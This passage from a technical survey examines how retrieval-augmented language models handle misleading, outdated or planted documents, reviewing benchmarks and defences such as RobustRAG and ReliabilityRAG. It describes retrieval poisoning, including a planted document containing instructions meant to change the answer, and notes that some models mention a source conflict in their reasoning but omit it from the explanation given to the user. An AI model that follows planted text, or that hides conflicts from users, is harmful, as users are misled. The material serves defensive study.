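Setiawan confirmed this for Llama on Natural Questions by replacing the remembered answer with the correct one in the NLI check. The share of correct answers lost with supportive text fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. With degraded text it fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, so memory cannot be the only cause there. The NLI model may be treating related passages that lack the answer as contradictions.

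The NLI check also fails when the model's memory and the passage contain the same error. Suppose a model wrongly remembers that Anne Archer sang the song, and the edited passage names Anne Archer too. The passage entails the remembered answer, so the check accepts it. Of 202 misleading questions from Natural Questions, Llama answered about 15 under this check and got all of them wrong. Shared errors are quite likely in practice, because a model may have learned the error from the same outdated page that the search returns.

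A model may have no answer from memory to compare with a private handbook. Phi had no answer from memory for 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so both checks nearly always kept its answer from the passages and lowered its answer rate on misleading text only from 13.6% to 13.0%. The checks would help about as little with the leave claim if the model had never seen the company's rules.

The main limits of GRAB-RAG are its small models and synthetic edits. In a sample of 200 edited passages, Setiawan judged 13% incoherent, such as one in which a brewery replaces the Dutch Empire as Indonesia's opponent. Excluding these raised the average answer rate across all policies on misleading text from 33.0% to 34.1%, so they did not cause the effect. Real misleading text is more varied than a passage with one changed name, and may be easier or harder to notice.

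The prompts also make it harder to say what counts as a failure. They tell the model to answer using only the provided text, and a model that answers "Anne Archer" has done so. Wang and colleagues use a similar instruction and treat the false answer as the one it requires. The models' memory was usually no help, so they often had no way to tell that the passage was wrong. The result is better read as a limit on what an instruction to abstain can achieve with one misleading source than as a measure of how careless the models were.

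### Political claims and Reddit posts

RAGuard, the benchmark in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, uses misleading text written by people. Zeng and colleagues collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, about half of them true according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They gathered 16,331 Reddit documents by searching for each claim. GPT-4 then judged each claim from one document at a time. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4's judgment matched PolitiFact's verdict, and as misleading if it was the opposite. This method labeled 16.4% of the documents supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated.

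Eight models then classified the claims as true or false. The table gives their accuracy without documents, with the one or five documents that a search ranked highest, and with only documents labelled misleading:

| Model | No documents | One | Five | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
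| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with retrieval than without it. Most lost a few points with an ordinary search, and o4-mini's loss of under one point could be due to chance. Retrieving five documents instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading document from 21.3% to 44.8%. Four of the eight models still did slightly better with five documents than with one, perhaps because they also got more supporting documents.

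People seemed to handle the documents better than the models did. Two participants with PhD-level training in related fields and two who knew little about politics judged 64 claims, first without a document and then with one. The documents improved the novices' accuracy and left the experts' high accuracy about the same. But there were only four participants, and they judged the same claims twice, so they could keep their first answers, whereas the models were not reminded of theirs.

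Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, a method meant to compensate for poor retrieval. A small evaluator scores each retrieved document for relevance. When the scores are inconclusive, the system searches the web and combines the results with the original documents. With Llama 2 as the answering model, accuracy fell from 50.6% without documents to 37.2% with Corrective RAG. The system searched the web in 70.1% of cases, but the pages it found, largely from Wikipedia, seldom showed whether a political claim was true.

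A misleading post can still be on topic, so a relevance evaluator would be expected to accept some of them. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Llama 2 was already about as accurate as guessing, and the benchmark counts any reply other than "true" or "false" as wrong, which could push a score below 50%. There is also no result for Llama 2 with the same documents and no correction, so it is unclear whether the method added to the harm from the misleading documents or just failed to prevent it.

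### How much RAGuard shows

The "misleading only" column is partly circular, because a document got that label when it made GPT-4 err. The labelling prompt also had GPT-4 count indirect support, so a vague post could qualify more easily. Other models share the weakness, however. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with the labels, and most of the other models lost more accuracy on these documents than GPT-4o did. But the column shows how models behave on documents selected because they fooled a model, and is weak evidence of how often a search would return one. The columns for ordinary searches avoid this problem because the labels don't affect which documents those searches return.

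The models may also have memorized the verdicts, since PolitiFact publishes them and most of these claims are older than the models. If so, accuracy without documents is higher than it would be on new claims, and "worse than no retrieval" exaggerates the harm. On a new claim, a guess is right half the time, so even mediocre documents might help. The two participants who knew little about politics did gain from the documents.

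RAGuard's most important limitation for a detector is that the models could not abstain. The prompt included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or incorrect, but allowed only "true" or "false" as answers. Nearly three-quarters of the documents were unrelated to the verdict, and for many of those the right answer is "not enough information". RAGuard therefore cannot show how many of its errors an abstaining verifier would avoid. GRAB-RAG and *MisleadQA* both allow abstention, and their results suggest that it would help much more with the unrelated documents than with those that seem to settle the claim.

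### Tests on newer models

The models in GRAB-RAG and RAGuard date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests cover stronger models, mostly as agents that run their own searches.

*DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks, each with records from which an agent can work out the answer. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records point to Brindle Components, though no document says so directly. In the second condition, the corpus also contains one short trade review that names Orison Fabrication. These are the results for the four models that did well without such a document:

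| Model | Accuracy with records only | Accuracy with one false summary added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Most of the new errors repeated the false summary. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every task, but when the summary was present, it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When it was given all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. So GPT-5.4 can usually detect that the summary is wrong when it has all the records, but as a search agent it often stops too early.

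A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 in the run used for these tests. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 and 67, but whoever wrote them knew what kind of error to expect. The tasks also favor the false answer by design, because it is the only one stated explicitly. When *DRNOISE* added a report that stated the true answer, the score rose to 63.

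A claim detector could easily face the same imbalance. For the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions, a similarity search will probably rank the trade review first, because the review states exactly that. The delivery records that refute the claim share few words with it.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long reports, including Gemini Deep Research. One misleading document raised the average share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The document's rank in the search results hardly mattered. The test used only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when asked to check them beforehand. Three of those models were then used inside the agents. Evidently, a model that can identify a false document when asked about it may not check one it comes across during other work.

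Other results look more reassuring. *IRB* (2026) finds that leading models often recognise irrelevant text and decline to answer, and stay accurate when retrieved text conflicts with what they learned in training. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but AI summaries above search results did worse.

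The quality of the misleading text may explain much of the disagreement. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, the text had only a name swapped, and models answered from what they had learned in training 47% of the time. In the other, the contrary text was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper also cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted what it had learned in training.

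In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), GPT and Claude models kept their own answer most often, while Gemini was closer to the open-weight models. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one. Gemini and the open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. A detector that reads only the explanation would miss those mentions of the conflict.

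The reassuring results mostly involve facts that a model already knows or can look up elsewhere. People often publish rebuttals of public falsehoods, so a chatbot with web search has a good chance of finding one. But if an employee asks about leave and the only document in the corpus that gives a number is an outdated handbook, the system has no other source to check it against.

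## Checking whether the evidence itself can be trusted

The superseded handbook reads exactly as it did when its rule was in force, so a verifier that sees only the claim and the page cannot notice the change. It needs information from outside the passage, such as another document or a record of who issued the page and when. (The model's own memory is also outside the passage, but Setiawan found that checking against it discards many correct answers.)

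### Agreement among independent sources

Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two of them copied the third, all three are wrong whenever the original is, which happens with probability 0.1. For a claim that was as likely true as false before the search, support from three independent sources leaves a 0.14% chance that it is false. Support from an original and its two copies leaves a 10% chance, the same as support from one source.

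A developer rarely knows which case applies. If c is the probability that the three share an origin, then

P(all wrong) = 0.1 × c + 0.001 × (1 − c)

A 1% chance that the sources share an origin doubles the risk from 0.001 to 0.002, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.011. As this chance grows, it soon matters more than the accuracy of the individual sources.

Fifty websites may republish one news agency report, so counting pages can greatly overstate the evidence. Comparing the wording catches verbatim copies but misses articles that paraphrase the same report, as well as articles written separately that rely on the same outdated page. To count independent sources, a detector would have to trace each page back to the document or observation it came from.

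Language models can make the same mistake when they read several passages at once. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, and the models had to choose between the two versions. When the tables carried source labels, the models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. The researchers then strengthened the social media side against a government source in three ways:

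| Social media side | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. Printing the text twice had a large effect, while naming a second source had little. The second source should have mattered more, because only it could be independent evidence.

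Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer without reasoning, so current models may do better. Removing duplicates would solve the problem in this test, but Schuster and colleagues warn that real collections are harder to deduplicate, and that it would be a mistake to do so without considering the source. A system might then keep the forum's copy of a rule and discard the official one.

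Requiring several sources also reduces coverage, because some true claims have only one. The handbook may be the only document that sets the leave limit, and any other page that mentions the limit probably repeats the handbook. A detector that required two independent sources would abstain on nearly every claim about company rules.

### A second search for contrary evidence

The detector can also search for documents that would contradict the claim, but searching for the claim's negation may not find them. To collect web pages on both sides of disputed questions, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searched for both. The two searches returned many of the same pages. For the leave claim, "annual leave carry-over limit" is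 probably a better query than "staff may not carry over ten days", because it does not favour pages that mention ten.

In an invented example, a verifier would pass 100 claims, 10 of which are false. A second search finds a contradicting document for 8 of the false claims, but it also finds a mistaken contradiction for 9 of the 90 true ones. If the detector abstains on all 17, the share of false claims among those it passes falls from 10% to 2.4%, but coverage falls to 83%, and 9 of the 17 withheld claims are true. The search also cannot catch an outdated leave rule if the corpus lacks the new handbook that replaced it.

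Zhu and colleagues tested two such checks on research agents that had adopted false conclusions from a single planted document. One prompted the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other sent the finished report to a second agent, which searched again and revised it claim by claim. Each check lowered the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, as did the two combined, but neither eliminated the problem. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the planted document, so it could find the same false support.

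Agents adopted the false conclusion much more often when they saw the document just before the final write-up than when they saw it earlier. On average, they adopted it in 40.5% of reports when they saw the document before starting work and 44.2% when they saw it during their research. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking evidence throughout the process, including the final synthesis.

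### Dates and provenance

Checking dates is the most direct way to avoid relying on a superseded handbook. For each document, the system needs to store the issuer, the period in which the document applies, and any document that replaces it. The system can then discard an expired rule before it reaches the verifier, or prefer the current version when two versions conflict.

A date check does not catch a typing error in a current guide or a new page that repeats an old figure. A newer document is also not always more authoritative, since last week's forum post does not override a two-year-old policy that is still in force. If the detector requires a date, it will abstain on every claim whose only evidence is undated. If it uses dates only to choose between conflicting documents, it will abstain less often but accept an outdated handbook when nothing contradicts it.

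Researchers disagree about how far to trust signals such as timestamps and search rank. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) relies on neither because someone planting false text can manipulate both. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses rank as a sign of reliability, and argues that a top position is hard to obtain because web search engines have had more than two decades to defend their rankings. That argument is reasonable for a major search engine, but it does not extend to a company database that ranks passages by similarity alone. A system can also include source authority in the ranking. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defences, describes RAGRank, which adds a measure of authority to each document's retrieval score.

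### Whether models weigh credibility

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found little sign that models are good at judging which source deserves trust, though leaving that judgment to the model would be simpler. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, disputed questions, each with one web paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported.

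Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though the line contributed no evidence. They conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. However, the comparison with people comes from earlier studies, not from readers of the same paragraphs. The models also saw no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment tested only credibility cues within the text.

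Tests from 2026 had more mixed results. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested did respond to named sources, at least until the text was repeated. Zhu and colleagues found that whether models adopted a false conclusion varied with the document's apparent authority and style. But responding to authority gives a model little protection when a false document carries the name of a respected institution, as many did in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

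In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) varied the credibility of documents separately from their relevance and accuracy. They replaced the search tools of 12 systems with a generator that wrote one document for each query. To make a document look untrustworthy, they gave it a web domain from a list of misleading and fake sites and wrote it in a matching style. Several open-weight agents overlooked these warning signs and still answered confidently. The content in those trials was relevant and factually correct, so the result does not show how often overlooking the signs would mislead the agents.

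None of these newer experiments repeats Wan and colleagues' comparison on current leading models, so it is unclear whether relevance still outweighs credibility for those models. Fine distinctions in credibility seem especially hard for models. In pilot runs for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a set of artificial websites for testing agents, models struggled to tell medium-credibility sites from high- or low-credibility ones, so the main tests left the medium sites out.

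### Judging each passage separately

When a model reads all the passages in one prompt, a single bad passage can change how it uses the rest. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. It discards replies of "I don't know", extracts keywords from the others, and keeps only the keywords that appear in enough replies. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

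For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 3 replies or one-fifth of the replies that gave an answer, whichever is smaller. With ten such replies, the minimum is two. A single bad passage can add each keyword only once, so it cannot introduce a new answer by itself.

This limit makes a guarantee possible, as a simple majority vote shows. Suppose nine sound passages give five votes to one answer, three to the runner-up, and one elsewhere. Adding one bad passage can raise the runner-up only to four, so the winner stays the same whatever that passage contains. For keywords, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that the bad passage could cause the system to keep, generate an answer from each set, and certify the question only if all the answers are correct.

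Using two small models, with one bad passage among ten, they certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Ordinary accuracy on the short-answer questions was 53% to 71%. The guarantee covers accidental errors as well as planted ones, because it allows the bad passage to contain anything. But useful, sound passages must outnumber bad ones, and each copy of an outdated rule counts as a separate bad passage. With five bad passages out of ten, they certified none of the questions.

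The certificate also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be sound. A developer can therefore use it to measure a system on test questions, but a running detector cannot obtain one for a new claim.

The keyword rule gives little protection when few passages answer the question. With five or fewer answers, the minimum is at most one, so keywords from a single passage can be accepted. If the old handbook is the only document that gives a leave limit, the other nine replies are "I don't know" and the rule keeps "ten days". Raising the minimum would exclude that answer, but it would also exclude a true rule that only one document states.

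Isolating passages also reduces coverage when support is spread over several of them, as with the rule on working weeks and its glossary. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that did not require combining passages. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

### Later versions of the defence

ReliabilityRAG chooses which documents to keep and gives those to the model in full, whereas reducing passages to keywords discards much of their content. To choose them, it gets an answer from each document separately and uses an NLI model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

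The table shows accuracy on questions about recent news, using GPT-4o mini and ten documents. The planted document contained instructions meant to change the answer:

| Method | No planted document | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements. Their theorem assumes that at most one-fifth of the documents are bad and that the NLI model's error rates are low. Under those conditions, the chance of keeping a bad document approaches zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect NLI model, the method tolerates bad documents as long as they make up less than half of the total.

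The system still cannot recognise copies. If one current handbook gives a limit of five days and three pages repeat the old limit of ten, the three pages form the largest consistent set. Rank would not help, because the system uses it only to break ties.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small combinations of passages, embeds them, and finds the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of the combinations. It then gives the model a weighted average of the embeddings from the combination at the centre of that region, without generating a separate answer for each passage. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy on a set of search questions was 71%, and the planted answer appeared only 1% of the time.

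The guarantee requires more than half of all the combinations to be free of bad passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are bad, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough, but if three are bad, only 21 are. The guarantee limits how far bad passages can move the final embedding, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is true. Changing "ten" to "five" barely moves an embedding, so an answer might contain a wrong number even if the shift is small.

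### Debate between documents

Sometimes retrieved documents give different answers that are all correct. A search for Michael Jordan's year of birth may return 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A method that keeps only the majority answer can discard the professor's birth year, which may appear in just one document.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that tests this problem together with misinformation. It has 500 questions, with an average of 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents each. On average, 3.84 of the documents support a valid answer, and the rest are irrelevant, low-quality, or edited to give a wrong answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no wrong one.

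MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate copy of the same model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its own document, and an aggregator summarises the answers and explains which ones seem sound. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers. The process ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. With five or six documents, it can take about 20 model calls per question.

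The table gives the share of RAMDocs questions that each system answered correctly:

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Llama's gain is nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. Debate helped much more on FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% for Llama and from 38.5% to 57.7% for Qwen. Rounds after the first contributed 5.3 of Llama's 15.8 points, so much of the benefit comes from reading the documents separately and comparing the answers once.

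Wang and colleagues also varied the balance of evidence. When one valid answer had a single document and the other had up to three, the accuracy of the simpler methods fell by up to 8%, while debate was more stable. Adding false documents lowered the accuracy of every method, including debate. As their number rose from one to three, against one document for each valid answer, the accuracy of the single prompt fell by 46%. Debate did better at each level. The agents have only the retrieved documents and the model's memory, so they cannot tell that a document is outdated if neither source contains the current rule.

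### Deciding between conflicting sources

Benchmarks differ in how a system should answer when its sources conflict. AVeriTeC, the set of real-world claims introduced earlier, has a label for claims that some evidence supports and other evidence refutes, which lets a system answer without a definite verdict. RAGuard requires a verdict of "true" or "false". Zeng and colleagues argue that this is stricter and closer to practical fact-checking, because a fact-checker has to reach a conclusion despite misleading material.

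Some conflicts between sources disappear when the question is more precise. Wan and colleagues found one page placing coral snakes in Africa and another placing them in the southern United States, because the name covers both Old World and New World species. Pages about the Florida panther conflicted because some described its decline and others its later recovery. A detector should add the missing species or date to the question before treating such pages as contradictory.

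When the conflict is real, one argument for abstaining is that people trust different sources, and Wan and colleagues note that users may not want a model to choose for them. Forcing a verdict also hides how divided the evidence is. Suppose one source supports a five-day limit with weight 0.9, another supports a ten-day limit with weight 0.9, and each leaves 0.1 undecided. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine such weights, discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, giving 47% to each limit and 5% to "undecided". Counting the contradiction as uncertainty instead gives 9% to each limit and 82% to "undecided". *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a rule of this second kind so that the disagreement remains visible to a later step.

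If a detector abstains whenever sources conflict, one poor source can block a well-supported verdict. If each retrieved passage has an independent 5% chance of seeming to contradict a true claim, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five passages and 64% with twenty. On a collection with as many misleading documents as RAGuard's, such a detector could lose much of its coverage.

Models seldom abstain on their own when evidence conflicts. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still tended to choose a side, although nothing in the tables showed which side was right. Adding source labels usually made little difference. *ConflictScore* (2026) tries to improve the choice with a prompt that shows the model the conflict and tells it to consider the quality, recency and credibility of the sources instead of following the majority.

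A test can give credit for both deciding and abstaining. In *DeepStress*, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, while an abstention scores

1 − (T × R × F)

where T, R and F are the shares of documents that look trustworthy, are relevant and are factually correct. Abstaining earns nothing when every document is sound and full marks when none is. If half the documents look untrustworthy but all are relevant and correct, it earns 0.5. Rousseau and colleagues can calculate this only because they control the documents, so a running system needs another way to estimate reliability.

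One option is to record how earlier conflicts between sources were resolved. Suppose the official handbook and team web pages have disagreed before, exactly one of them was right each time, and the handbook was right in 95% of cases. If they disagree again, a claim that matches the handbook has a 5% chance of being false. Under the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule, the detector should pass a claim if this chance is below 10%, flag it if the chance is above 50%, and abstain in between, so it can pass this claim. If the handbook had been right only 80% of the time, the chance would be 20% and the detector should abstain. A claim that matches only the team page would have a 95% or 80% chance of being false, and the detector should flag it either way.
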